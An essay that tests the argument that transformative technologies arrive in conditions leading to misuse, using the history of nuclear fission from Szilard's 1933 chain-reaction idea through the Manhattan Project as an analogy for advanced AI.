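# Nuclear weapons as an analogy for advanced AI: do transformative technologies arrive in conditions that lead to misuse?

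## The argument and what it has to show

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, discovered nuclear fission, in which a uranium nucleus can split in two when struck by a neutron, releasing energy. Nine months later the Second World War began in Europe. In August 1945 the United States dropped fission bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

This history has become a standard comparison for artificial intelligence. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks it has won out over all other comparisons, including electricity and the Industrial Revolution. One form of the comparison is about timing. Scientists discovered fission when the great powers were about to go to war, and governments first used it to make a weapon. Some people conclude that the technology never had a fair chance of being used well. They ask whether the same is happening to advanced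 AI, meaning the most capable systems that companies now build and the more capable ones they expect to build.

### Five premises

Step by step, the argument goes like this:

1. The conditions of emergence of a technology shape how people use it.
2. Nuclear technology emerged in wartime.
3. That made good use of it unlikely.
4. Transformative technologies tend to emerge in such conditions.
5. Advanced AI is emerging in such conditions.

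The conclusion is that people will probably misuse advanced AI.

Conditions of emergence are the political, military and economic circumstances in which people discover, develop and first use a technology. A transformative technology changes how societies live, work or fight on a large scale. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, similarly writes of technology that "changes the shape of human affairs". Misuse is use that does serious harm which the users could have avoided. People still dispute whether the bombing of Japan fits this definition, because they disagree about whether the harm was avoidable. The magazine editor Freda Kirchwey, in The Nation's *Atom Bomb* (1945), wrote of "wholesale slaughter" and in the same passage judged that, as military strategy, nobody had ever spent two billion dollars better.

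The five premises need different kinds of support. Dates are enough to settle the second. The third is a judgement about a single case, and defending it requires saying what would have happened without the war. The fourth covers a whole class of technologies, so evidence about nuclear weapons alone cannot establish it.

The conclusion about AI does not strictly need premise 4. If companies and governments are building AI in bad circumstances, that is a reason to worry even without a general pattern in history. A general pattern would add a reason to expect bad circumstances before looking, and to doubt that anyone can improve them. The step from premise 3 to premise 5 also needs support, because the conditions that led to the misuse of fission might do less damage with a technology that has different properties.

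This worry appeared in print within weeks of Hiroshima, when The Nation published "Everybody's Atom" by J. D. Bernal, an Irish physicist and chemist who had done scientific work for the D-Day landings. Officials were promising that atomic energy would bring liberation and prosperity, but the public was doubtful. Kreitner (2026), in *This AI Panic Is Nothing New*, quotes Bernal's explanation that people knew little about atoms but had "considerable experience of the behavior of men, corporately and individually". Bernal thought that science's past service to "human destruction" was a bad omen "for the beneficent use of these more powerful forces". In The Nation's retelling, science had "always" contributed to destruction, but that word is outside the quotation marks, so it is unclear how broad a claim Bernal meant to make.

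Bernal certainly made sweeping claims elsewhere. A University of Bristol teaching page quotes his claim that most significant technical and scientific advances "owe their origin directly to military or naval requirements", and asks students whether it is true. That claim is close to premise 4. His remark about the behaviour of men is a different idea, and it fits poorly with the argument from conditions. If people can be relied on to misuse whatever they get, the war hardly matters, because fission would have gone badly in peacetime too. Bernal presumably thought that the use of fission was still open, since he argued about who should control it. A member of the Communist Party of Great Britain, he rejected President Truman's picture of the American government as trustee of the new force and wanted all humanity to control it.

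### Fission, reactors and bombs

Whether the use of fission was open depends partly on the physics.

A uranium nucleus contains 92 protons, which repel one another, and the force that binds them is barely strong enough to hold them together. In *Richard Rhodes — The making of the atomic bomb*, the historian Richard Rhodes, talking to Patel, compared the nucleus to a wobbly balloon full of water. A neutron can drift in because it has no electric charge and the protons don't repel it. The nucleus then wobbles harder and sometimes undergoes fission, pinching into two lighter nuclei that fly apart.

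Each split also releases two or three neutrons. If these split other nuclei, the result is a chain reaction, in which the number of splits can double with each generation, from 1 to 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Rhodes puts the number of generations in a typical bomb at about 80. Eighty doublings come to roughly 10²⁴, about the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. In a small lump, too many neutrons escape through the surface and the reaction dies out. The critical mass is the smallest amount of material that keeps the reaction going.

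Most uranium is unsuitable for a bomb. The metal is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons, and only 0.7 per cent of it is uranium-235, which splits readily. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which mostly absorbs neutrons without splitting. The two are chemically identical, so ordinary chemical processes cannot separate them, and engineers have to use the tiny difference in mass. Ord estimates that this separation took about 60 per cent of the budget of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the bomb.

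Using plutonium avoids the need to separate uranium isotopes. When uranium-238 absorbs a neutron, it decays in two steps into plutonium, which splits about as readily as uranium-235. Because plutonium is a different element, chemists can extract it from the uranium. A team under Glenn Seaborg first isolated it in early 1941, but making kilograms of it requires a reactor.

A reactor and a bomb use the same reaction at different speeds. In a reactor, operators keep the chain reaction steady, so that each fission causes one more on average, and the heat can make steam to generate electricity. Early designs used graphite or heavy water to slow the neutrons. Slow neutrons split uranium-235 more easily, so these reactors could run on natural uranium. A bomb needs highly concentrated uranium-235 or plutonium, brought together very fast. It also needs fast neutrons, because with slow ones the heat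 would drive the material apart before much of it had split. A reactor can explode, as one did at Chernobyl, but not on the scale of a nuclear bomb.

Fission is a dual-use technology, one with both civilian and military uses. A single reactor can supply a city with power and a weapons programme with plutonium. Physicists saw both uses almost immediately. One of Robert Oppenheimer's students told Rhodes that within a week of the news reaching Berkeley, Oppenheimer's blackboard had a drawing of a reactor and a bomb on it. The physics did not determine which of them governments would fund first.

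### Other nuclear analogies

The argument from conditions is one of several nuclear analogies for AI, and people often shift from one to another. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, describes an analogy with the chain reaction. Little happens as fissile material accumulates until it reaches critical mass, and then the reaction moves too fast for the people who assembled the material to keep up. AI might likewise reach a level at which it improves itself faster than anyone can follow. Grace distinguishes this from the jump in explosive power. In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT, and by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as potent. That jump came from switching from chemical to nuclear energy, and Grace sees no obvious counterpart to it in AI.

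Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have both pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, as a model for overseeing AI. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* rejects that model, chiefly because AI is a general-purpose technology, used across most of the economy as electricity is. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* is about deterrence and the short American monopoly on the bomb. Martin and Halina, in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, challenge calls for a crash programme to build AI. Gibbons compares the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, with the heads of AI companies, who decide when to release a model.

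The argument from conditions can hold even if other comparisons between nuclear weapons and AI fail. For example, nuclear inspections may be a hopeless model for software, but both technologies could still have arrived at a bad time.

### Discovery, development, first use

"Emerged in wartime", in premise 2, runs three dates together.

Nuclear fission was discovered in December 1938, when Europe was barely at peace. Hahn published almost at once despite his worries about the Nazi regime.

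Development is harder to date, because governments committed to it at different times. Ord finds moderate political backing in Germany from 1939 and in Britain from 1940. A badly run committee with little money oversaw the American programme for its first three years. Over the last three years of the war, the programme spent more than a hundred times as much as in the previous three.

The Americans hurried to build an atomic bomb because they feared Germany would build one. Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, as Deutsches Historisches Museum's *The Race for the Atomic Bomb* recounts. Ten weeks later, on 16 July, the Americans tested their first bomb in the New Mexico desert, and they first used the weapon in August.

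That fear is the standard example of a perceived race, in which one side believes, rightly or wrongly, that a rival is close to the same technology. Historians differ on how long the fear lasted. According to Bowler and Morus (2020), the Allies found out only after the war that there had been nothing to fear. Makhijani (2025), in *The Nuclear Road Not Taken*, argues that it was clear by December 1944 that Germany had no viable project, and that the Americans then sped up to have bombs ready before the war ended. If he is right, the perceived race explains why development began, but not why it continued for the last eight months or how the target was chosen.

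A technology can face one set of conditions when scientists discover it and another when somebody first uses it, so anyone who argues that conditions shape use has to say which date matters. The effect of those conditions may also last long after any of these dates through lock-in, in which an early design or institution persists because people built later choices around it.

### Accident or tendency

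Premises 1 to 3 can all be true while premise 4 is false. Matthew Yglesias's Slow Boring article *The tragedy of the Manhattan Project* unintentionally provides a good example. He imagines that the German cabinet of 1930, under Heinrich Brüning, spends its way out of the Depression. Hitler never takes power, there is no great war, and nobody decides that the government should pour money into following up the fission experiments of 1938 and 1939. Research reactors are slowly developed first, followed by attempts at cheap electricity, with military offshoots along the way. Yglesias admits that this is speculative. If he is right, the war did lasting harm to nuclear technology, as premises 1 to 3 require, but the cause was German economic policy, which had nothing to do with uranium. That gives no reason to expect the next technology to coincide with a war.

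The chance reading is that nuclear technology coincided with a world war by accident, so its history is weak evidence about what comes next. The two world wars filled about ten years of the twentieth century, and fission took a little under seven years to get from discovery to first use in war. A seven-year period placed at random in that century would overlap one of the wars roughly one time in four, so a single overlap needs no special explanation.

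On the tendency reading, the overlap was to be expected, either because conflict leads people to develop dangerous technologies or because those technologies create conflict. The first mechanism is mostly about money. Bernal, in the passage that University of Bristol students read, says that governments at war will pay more than they would for any civil need, and that "in war, novelty is at a premium". American spending on the bomb fits this account very well. The second mechanism is fear. Rhodes told Patel that France, the Soviet Union, Britain, the United States and Japan all began thinking about a bomb once the news of fission was out, and that two refugee physicists in Britain concluded in 1940 that the only protection against such a weapon was to have one. Each country's research then gives other countries a reason to start their own. Using the weapon can also increase the fear. Kreitner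 cites an October 1945 editorial which held that dropping the bomb had worsened the growing tension between the West and the Soviet Union.

Much of the disagreement comes from looking at different dates. The chance reading is most plausible for the discovery and the tendency reading for development, because war can lead governments to fund a weapon but cannot create the fact of nature it depends on. Rhodes thinks the bomb was "essentially inevitable" even without the war, but would have taken longer. *Reflections on Making the Atomic Bomb* says that without the Manhattan Project it would have arrived several years later, and probably in several countries at once. On both accounts, the war determined how soon the bomb arrived and perhaps which country had it first. Peace would not have prevented the bomb, but there would have been no World War II in which the United States could use it.

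The choice of reading matters a good deal for AI. If nuclear technology arrived in bad conditions by chance, then chance would determine AI's conditions separately. In 2022 Ord thought those conditions looked better: the world was not on the brink of total war, the new technologies were not weapons, and there would hopefully be no arms race of the same kind. Any bad conditions would result from particular decisions that people could reverse. The tendency reading removes most of these grounds for optimism. If a powerful technology itself attracts military money and frightened rivals, then AI should attract them too, and a government that settled one dispute could expect the technology to cause another.

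The hope is limited in any case, because bad luck can recur. Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, complains that people reach for historical analogies because the stories end tolerably (the arms race was managed, the West won the Cold War) and so miss what is new. That criticism hardly applies to the five premises, which lead to Hiroshima, but it might apply to the chance reading if anyone took that reading as a promise of a good outcome.

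Premise 4 also depends on what "such conditions" means. If it means a world war, few technologies qualify and the premise looks weak. If it means serious rivalry between states, nearly every year of the twentieth century qualifies, and the premise is true even of harmless technologies such as zips and frozen food. Showing a real tendency would require evidence that dangerous technologies arrive during conflict more often than harmless ones do. For fission, the narrower question is whether the approach of war had anything to do with what chemists in Berlin were looking for in 1938.

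## 1933 to 1939: why fission was discovered on the eve of war

The chemists in Berlin were trying to identify elements heavier than uranium. They were following up work that physicists in Rome had begun in 1934 out of curiosity about the nucleus, and neither group was looking for a source of power or a weapon. Leo Szilard, in London, was looking for a way to release nuclear energy, but he was interested in the wrong elements.

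### Szilard's chain reaction

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, left Berlin in 1933 to escape the Nazi persecution of Jews. That September he read that Ernest Rutherford, the world's leading nuclear physicist, had dismissed atomic power as "moonshine". Rutherford had good reason to, because when his colleagues fired protons at lithium, each nucleus they split gave off a great deal of energy, but so few protons hit a nucleus that the machine used more energy than the reactions released. Szilard (1968), in *Reminiscences*, describes stopping at a red light on Southampton Row and realizing as he crossed that if an element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough piece of it would sustain a chain reaction.

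The year before, he had read *The World Set Free*, a novel by H. G. Wells in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities, so he worried about bombs from the start. In 1934 he applied for a patent on the idea and assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He did not yet know which element would work. He suspected beryllium because published masses suggested that its nucleus should fall apart, but the mass listed for helium was wrong. He then wanted to hire someone to test all 92 elements. Chaim Weizmann, the chemist and Zionist leader, tried to raise the £2,000 this required but failed.

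A search through all 92 elements would have included uranium, but the historian Alex Wellerstein, talking to Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, was unsure whether £2,000 would have brought fission forward by several years. Szilard expected a nucleus to shed a neutron or two and did not know that it could break in half, and Wellerstein did not rate him highly as an experimenter. Wellerstein also thought that other physicists had fair grounds for treating Szilard as "kind of a crank" in 1934, since the patent presupposed a process that nobody had observed. By late 1938 Szilard had ruled out another candidate, indium, and given up. On 21 December, the day before Hahn and Strassmann submitted their paper, he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent.

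### Rome, Paris and Berlin

In 1934, Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons. They were working through the elements in order of atomic number, which is the number of protons in the nucleus. In many elements, the nucleus captured the neutron, which then turned into a proton and emitted an electron, turning the atom into the next element up. Uranium, element 92, was the heaviest element known, so the same process should have produced a new element, number 93.

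Fermi's group found signs of more than four new radioactive substances, instead of one or two. *On the belated discovery of fission* (Pearson, 2015) reconstructs Fermi's reasoning. Fermi took a substance with a half-life of 13 minutes (the time in which half of a sample decays) and showed chemically that it was none of the elements from 86 to 92. Physicists believed that a neutron could knock nothing heavier than an alpha particle, a cluster of two protons and two neutrons, out of a nucleus. Fermi therefore ignored the lighter elements and concluded that he had made element 93 or a heavier one. According to *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), he thought it too early to announce new elements, but the Italian press announced them. He received a Nobel Prize partly for this work in December 1938, twelve days before Hahn and Strassmann submitted the paper that overturned his conclusion.

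The German chemist Ida Noddack pointed out almost immediately, in 1934, that Fermi had not ruled out the possibility that uranium was breaking into two or more pieces of similar size. Fermi knew of the suggestion but did nothing about it, and his colleagues could not clearly remember why. One of them, Emilio Segrè, later suspected that her reputation was the problem, because she and her husband had wrongly claimed to have discovered element 43. By Pearson's account, the radioactivity that Fermi attributed to a new heavy element came from element 43. Most physicists did not read the journal she published in, and Szilard, who would surely have pursued the idea, never heard of it.

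A calculation also supported the physicists' view that uranium would not split. A charged fragment leaving a nucleus has to get through an energy barrier created by the electrical repulsion between the fragment and the rest of the nucleus. In George Gamow's 1928 theory of alpha decay, the chance of getting through falls exponentially as the product of the two charges rises. That product is 2 × 90 = 180 when uranium emits an alpha particle and 46 × 46 = 2,116 when it splits evenly. For slow neutrons striking uranium, Pearson puts the probability of an even split at 10⁻⁴⁵³ times that of ejecting an alpha particle.

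This calculation assumed that the neutron knocked out one small cluster without disturbing the rest of the nucleus. In 1936 Niels Bohr, in Copenhagen, proposed that the neutron shares its energy with the whole nucleus. Any fragment would still have to escape through the barrier. Yet physicists could already work out from the masses of nuclei that splitting uranium would release spare neutrons and about 200 million electron volts, compared with a few electron volts for an energetic chemical reaction. Werner Heisenberg had established the outline of this in 1933, but apparently nobody applied it to splitting uranium until after fission was discovered.

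Two groups took up the puzzle after the Rome group dropped it in 1935: Hahn, Strassmann and the physicist Lise Meitner in Berlin, and Irène Joliot-Curie and Pavel Savić in Paris. In 1936 Strassmann claimed evidence of barium, element 56, but Meitner told him to leave that to the physicists and throw his results in the garbage. By 1937 the Berlin group had identified at least nine different decays and needed increasingly odd assumptions to explain them. In 1938 the Paris group found a substance that behaved like lanthanum, element 57. The substance was lanthanum, but they could not believe that uranium had turned into an element 35 places lower in the periodic table.

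Meitner, who was of Jewish origin, fled to Sweden that year. In November Hahn and Strassmann found what looked like radium, element 88. Chemists extracted radium by adding barium, which behaves so similarly that it carries the radium along, and then separating the two by repeated crystallisation. But however often Hahn and Strassmann crystallised the mixture, the radioactivity stayed with the barium, and in December they accepted that the supposed radium was itself barium. They published reluctantly, warning that the result "goes against all previous experience in nuclear physics".

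Hahn wrote to Meitner asking for an explanation, and she worked one out over Christmas with her nephew Otto Frisch, a physicist at Bohr's institute. They treated the nucleus as a drop of liquid and estimated that at about 100 protons, the repulsion between them would cancel the surface tension. Uranium is near that limit, so a single captured neutron can split it. Gamow's calculation for a fragment escaping from inside the nucleus doesn't apply, because the whole nucleus changes shape. When Frisch explained the idea to Bohr, Bohr exclaimed, "Oh, what idiots we have all been!" On 13 January 1939 Frisch detected the fragments with an ionisation chamber, a simple instrument that registers the electrical charge fast particles leave in a gas.

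### An earlier or later discovery

Pearson reports that Segrè and his Rome colleague Edoardo Amaldi each suggested physicists could have found fission as early as 1935. The case for this is good, because Frisch's experiment was no harder in 1935 than in 1939, and Fermi had come very close to doing it. Fermi was looking for alpha particles, and he wrapped his uranium in aluminium foil to block the ones it emits by itself, but the foil also stopped the fission fragments. Other groups apparently saw the large pulses that Frisch later saw and blamed their electronics.

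None of these mistakes had anything to do with the coming war. Nazi policy drove Meitner out of the laboratory months before the result, but it is hard to see how her departure made it come sooner.

Pearson mentions three possible effects of an earlier discovery, without arguing for any of them. The war might have become nuclear sooner. Fear of nuclear weapons might have prevented the war, which would also have let the Nazi regime survive. Or the same fear might have started it sooner, as each side tried to destroy the other's nuclear installations with ordinary bombs.

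An earlier discovery of fission would have led to an earlier nuclear war only if governments had worked quickly in peacetime. Hiroshima was bombed six years and eight months after the barium result. If fission had been discovered in mid-1935 and the bomb had taken just as long, it would have been ready in early 1942, with Germany undefeated. But the American programme did most of its spending in the last three years of that interval, during the war. In the late 1930s, neither the US Army nor the US Navy spent more than seven million dollars a year on all research. A discovery in 1935 might have stayed in university laboratories until 1939 and brought the bomb forward by much less than three and a half years. It is also unclear who would have built it first, since in 1935 Fermi was still in Mussolini's Italy and Meitner in Berlin.

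Fear of a nuclear weapon could have prevented or hastened the war only if leaders had believed in a weapon that nobody had built. Few officials took it that seriously even in 1939, when fission was in the newspapers. To prevent the war, the fear would also have had to deter Hitler. To hasten it, leaders would also have had to know where to drop the bombs. An earlier nuclear war therefore seems the least far-fetched of Pearson's possibilities.

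A later discovery is less plausible. If Hahn and Strassmann had found barium at the end of 1942, the same interval would have put the bomb in the summer of 1949, well after the Second World War. But that assumes everyone would have missed fission for four more years, even though two laboratories were already close to finding it. Pearson thinks Savić would soon have solved the lanthanum problem if someone had reminded him of Noddack's paper.

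A one-year delay is more plausible and might have had worse consequences. Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* that scientists in Germany, France and Britain stopped publishing on fission once war broke out in September 1939. If Hahn and Strassmann had needed another year, or if war had come over Czechoslovakia in the autumn of 1938, they would have made the discovery in wartime Berlin and might well not have published it.

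So fission could have been discovered several years earlier, or perhaps a year later, for reasons unrelated to international politics. This supports the view that the discovery itself came on the eve of war by chance.

### What physicists expected in 1939

Bohr carried the news to the United States, and he and Fermi announced it at a conference in Washington on 26 January. Several American laboratories confirmed fission within days. The physicist Luis Alvarez, in Berkeley, read about it in the *San Francisco Chronicle*.

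Most physicists thought a bomb was conceivable but a long way off. Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", by which he meant about ten per cent. His Columbia colleague Isidor Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote if it means we may die of it. Bohr argued in April that separating enough uranium-235 "would take the entire efforts of a country". People expected a device made without separation to contain tons of natural uranium, and even Szilard thought a bomb would probably be too heavy for an aeroplane. Oppenheimer was less cautious, writing in February that a ten-centimetre cube of uranium deuteride, a compound of uranium and heavy hydrogen, "might very well blow itself to hell".

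Physicists discussed all this in public, and reporters covered their argument at the American Physical Society's April meeting about whether a bomb was practical. Badash and colleagues found no record of anyone there raising a moral objection. They think the weapon seemed too distant to prompt one, and that the Nazi threat made such objections seem irrelevant. The novelist C. P. Snow, who edited the magazine *Discovery*, did raise one in print on the eve of the war, writing that nobody who had seen "human selfishness and frailty" could trust people with such a weapon. But he already saw a race with Germany, and he concluded that if a bomb was possible someone had to build it, because every large laboratory would get the same results and America had better get there first.

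### Szilard's attempt to stop publication

Szilard wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to circulate their results privately, but he did not ask anyone to stop experimenting. In the version his friends settled on, authors would still send papers to journals, which would delay printing but record the date each paper arrived so that nobody lost credit.

Szilard approached Fermi at the end of January, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, Irène's husband, who led a team working on fission in Paris. Szilard told him that a cable might follow if the Americans agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie, mentioning that he was working on fission but saying nothing about secrecy. Weeks went by without a cable, and the Paris team assumed Szilard had dropped the idea.

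A chain reaction was possible only if fission released enough neutrons. Szilard borrowed $2,000 from an inventor and rented a gram of radium, and on 3 March he and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons at Columbia. Fermi's team found them too. German troops occupied the rest of the Czech lands on 15 March, and the Columbia physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the next day. A few days later Szilard and another Hungarian, Edward Teller, pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi disagreed but accepted that he was in the minority. Then they learned that the Paris team had just reported the neutrons in *Nature*.

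Szilard thought secrecy was still worthwhile, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission. He and his friends won promises of support from the British physicists Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, a rival group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington, and the editor of the *Physical Review*. Bohr went along, though he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré, cabled the proposal to Paris. The French called it "very reasonable" but too late, and when Szilard pressed them, Joliot-Curie replied that he favoured publishing. On 7 April his team sent *Nature* a paper estimating three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), and it appeared on 22 April.

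Weart pieced together the French team's reasons for rejecting the secrecy pact from letters and interviews. Joliot-Curie disliked secrecy on principle. His team expected industrial power long before bombs and needed to be first in order to raise money for it. They could hardly believe that every laboratory would keep to the pact because, as far as they knew, only two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group were behind it. A press release had wrongly claimed that the Carnegie group had already published the same finding. They also doubted that papers passed around four countries would stay out of German and Soviet hands.

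George Pegram, the head of physics at Columbia, decided to publish. Szilard believed that a misunderstanding had swayed him. Rabi had visited Illinois, found that a physicist there knew the results, and concluded that they were no longer secret. But the physicist knew them from Szilard, who had sworn him to secrecy.

### Open science or the approach of war

Most of these objections, including those about priority, funding and the habit of publishing, would have applied in peacetime. Szilard had tried a similar scheme in Britain in 1935, when war seemed further off, and failed. Physicists there found scientific secrecy alien and suspected him of wanting to make money from his patents. By 1939 much of the field supported him. The comparison is imperfect, because fission had been discovered by then, whereas the mechanisms he had proposed earlier did not work.

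Events in America in 1940 are better evidence. That spring Fermi measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons, which determined whether graphite would work in a reactor. He lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the figure secret, but Pegram now took Szilard's side. In June, as France was falling, the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journals to send him fission papers for review before printing them. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier, but that "we are in many respects essentially on a war basis". The United States was still neutral, and the physicists ran the review system without the government.

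So the threat of war made secrecy easier to achieve, and secrecy failed in 1939 mainly because of open science. But the threat of war also limited what secrecy could accomplish. Szilard's scheme deliberately left out German and Soviet scientists, so at best it could slow them down. Fear of Germany also made it very hard to propose not doing the research, and nobody seems to have tried.

It is uncertain whether success in April 1939 would have mattered. Weart thinks the campaign came "within an inch of success" and failed disastrously. Only Paris and Columbia were doing this kind of neutron experiment, so a delay of months seems plausible, but a delay of years does not. Secrecy about carbon may have had a larger effect. German scientists mismeasured its neutron absorption later in 1940, gave up on graphite, and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Wellerstein told Grace that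 the failed campaign at least got physicists used to reviewing papers for security, a practice that eventually became part of the Manhattan Project's secrecy.

### How soon governments reacted

The French paper of 22 April prompted action in Germany and Britain within a week. On 24 April two Hamburg chemists, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth, wrote to the German War Office about a possible explosive. On 26 April a British minister asked the Treasury and the Foreign Office to obtain Belgian uranium. On 29 April a conference called by the German education ministry decided to secure all the uranium in Germany. By September Germany was the only great power with a military office working solely on fission. The paper may also have prompted Soviet physicists to write to their Academy of Sciences.

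The United States had heard earlier but did less. Fermi briefed the Navy in March, but its officers were more interested in submarine engines than in bombs. The Navy offered the Carnegie Institution $1,500. When Szilard asked for money that summer, the Navy's adviser told him that it had almost no way to provide any. Work was slow to resume even after President Roosevelt received a letter on the subject from Albert Einstein in October. According to Szilard, nobody in the country ran an experiment aimed at a chain reaction in natural uranium between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940.

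American officials had the same papers as the Europeans, and could consult Fermi, Szilard and, for some months, Bohr in person. The obvious difference was that they did not expect to be at war within the year. But Britain did expect war, and its government's chief scientific adviser, Henry Tizard, thought a bomb could not be made. When war came, British physicists nearly dropped uranium research for work that promised quicker results. An approaching war can speed up research on a new weapon, but once the fighting starts, that research has to compete with other war work.

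Still, Physics History Network's *Nuclear Fission, 1938-1942* attributes the funding, staff and institutional support for the later research to fear of a Nazi weapon. The way governments came to develop fission therefore fits the view that transformative technologies tend to arrive in conditions that lead to misuse. But this isn't evidence that the war caused the discovery, which came out of a chemical puzzle that had been open since 1934.

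## 1939 to 1945: how the war led from discovery to use

Einstein's letter got President Roosevelt's attention but very little money. Roosevelt set up a Uranium Committee in October 1939. The American programme spent about $15 million over the next three years and about $1.8 billion over the three after that, according to figures Ord takes from the official history by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson. Officials had feared Germany from the start, so that fear can't explain the increase in spending by itself. They also had to believe that scientists could finish a bomb before the war was over.

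### From a memorandum to a commitment

That belief came from Britain. In early 1940 Otto Frisch, by then in Birmingham, and Rudolf Peierls, another refugee physicist, calculated what fast neutrons would do in nearly pure uranium-235. The year before, Francis Perrin in Paris had published an estimate of 44 tons for the critical mass of uranium. Frisch and Peierls estimated "a pound or two" for uranium-235. This was much too low (the Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of enriched uranium), but it implied that an aeroplane could carry the weapon.

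In March 1940, the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (Frisch and Peierls, 1940) warned the British government that no shelter would protect people from an atomic bomb. Frisch and Peierls wanted production to start quickly so that Britain could counter the threat of a German bomb, even if it never meant to attack with its own. They also thought it "quite possible" that nobody in Germany had yet had the idea, so they knew from the beginning that the race was a guess. They also warned that the bomb would probably kill large numbers of civilians, which might make it "unsuitable as a weapon for use by this country".

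The government asked a group of scientists, the MAUD Committee, to check the idea. The Ministry of Aircraft Production issued the committee's *Report by M.A.U.D. Committee on the Use of Uranium for a Bomb* in July 1941. The committee expected a bomb to need 10 kilograms of uranium-235 and to explode with the force of about 3,600 tons of TNT. According to *The Manhattan Project*, an online history, the committee estimated that the work would take about two years. It also estimated that a plant making ten bombs a year would cost $20 million. Ord calculates that the American uranium plants cost more than 40 times as much. The report that persuaded the Americans was roughly right about the weapon but greatly underestimated the cost of making it.

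American officials needed persuading that uranium research was worth pursuing during the war. In May 1941 the physicist Arthur Compton chaired a committee on uranium for the National Academy of Sciences. He wrote in *Report of the Uranium Committee* that the country must not risk letting an enemy be the first to put fission to military use. But he acknowledged that further results might show the work wasn't worth doing when the military needed physicists for other things. James Conant, the president of Harvard and a senior official in war research, had wanted to postpone uranium research until after the war.

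Lyman Briggs, who ran the Uranium Committee, filed away his copy of the MAUD report without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had responded. He told Ernest Lawrence about the British results, and both men pressed for action. According to OSTI, an information office of the US Department of Energy, Vannevar Bush, who directed American war research, had Compton's committee look again, partly to verify the British figures. By September Conant had changed his mind. Nuclear Museum's *Moving Forward* (2014) quotes him telling colleagues that if someone was going to make such a weapon, "we must do it first".

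According to Belfield's essay on mistaken arms races, *Are you really in a race?* (2022), Roosevelt approved the programme on 9 October 1941. A month later the National Academy of Sciences committee (1941) reported that explosive fission might become the predominant factor in military action within a few years. Bush forwarded the report on 27 November. Japan then attacked Pearl Harbor, and Roosevelt replied to Bush on 19 January 1942.

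So the president committed to the project two months before his country was at war, expecting that it might soon be. The refugees, the feared rival and the British results had all come from the war in Europe. The war was also Conant's reason for wanting to shelve the project, and he dropped his objection only when he saw plans for a definite weapon.

### Two billion dollars

Leslie Groves, an Army engineer, took over the bomb project in September 1942. He could claim the highest priority rating for materials whenever he needed it. *“Always” the target?* (Makhijani, 1995) reports that the project at times used this rating more than all other American programmes combined. It borrowed over 12,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to wind electromagnets, and by the end of the war its uranium plants were using nearly one per cent of the country's electricity. Because money was plentiful, Groves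 could pursue a uranium bomb and a plutonium bomb at once, and try several methods of separating uranium without knowing which would work.

At its peak in June 1944, the project employed a little over 125,000 people, nearly one in 1,000 Americans and about one in 500 workers. Conditions were bad and many left, so about half a million people worked on it at some point.

Ord puts the programme's spending in 1944 at about 0.4 per cent of GDP. This fits his other numbers, since it cost about 0.75 per cent of one year's GDP in total and 51 per cent of that spending came in 1944, which works out to 0.38 per cent. Elsewhere he puts peak use at about a two-thousandth of GDP, or 0.05 per cent, which is too low by a factor of about eight.

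Spending 0.38 per cent of GDP on a single untested weapon was an enormous bet, but the sum was small by the standards of the war. Ord calculates that the whole programme cost as much as nine days of American war spending, and that the country spent nearly three times as much on clothing for its forces.

The war also let officials spend the money without explaining it. In 1944 Senator Harry Truman wanted to investigate the expensive project that seemed to produce nothing, and the War Department refused. Roosevelt had already reserved nuclear policy for a small political committee, and Bush told the scientists to build the bomb and leave policy alone. Secrecy limited scientific checking too. In 1942 Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. He and his colleagues correctly calculated that it would not, but no outside scientist could review their work, even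 though an error could have killed everyone.

### Five programmes in the same war

All five major powers in the war looked into nuclear weapons. The German budget in this table comes from *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026), and most of the rest of the table comes from Ord.

| Country | Government backing | Wartime effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
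| United States | Minor from 1939, major from 1942 | 125,000 people at the peak; $1.83 billion | Tested a bomb in July 1945 |
| Britain | Moderate from 1940 | Led on theory, then worked with the Americans | Tested its own bomb in 1952 |
| Germany | Moderate from 1939; the army pulled out in 1942 | About 10 million marks | Never achieved a self-sustaining reactor |
| Soviet Union | Official from 1939, cut back in 1941, moderate from 1943 | About 20 scientists and 30 support staff in 1943 | Tested a bomb in 1949 |
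| Japan | Moderate from 1941 | About 100 researchers; short of uranium | No bomb |

The Soviet case shows most clearly how war could slow the work. When Germany invaded in 1941, the government gave its nuclear programme much lower priority. Rivalry then helped revive it. By early 1942 Soviet spies had reported that the Americans, British and Germans were all working on a bomb, and the government expanded its programme that year. It expanded the programme far more after Hiroshima proved that the weapon worked. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one or two years.

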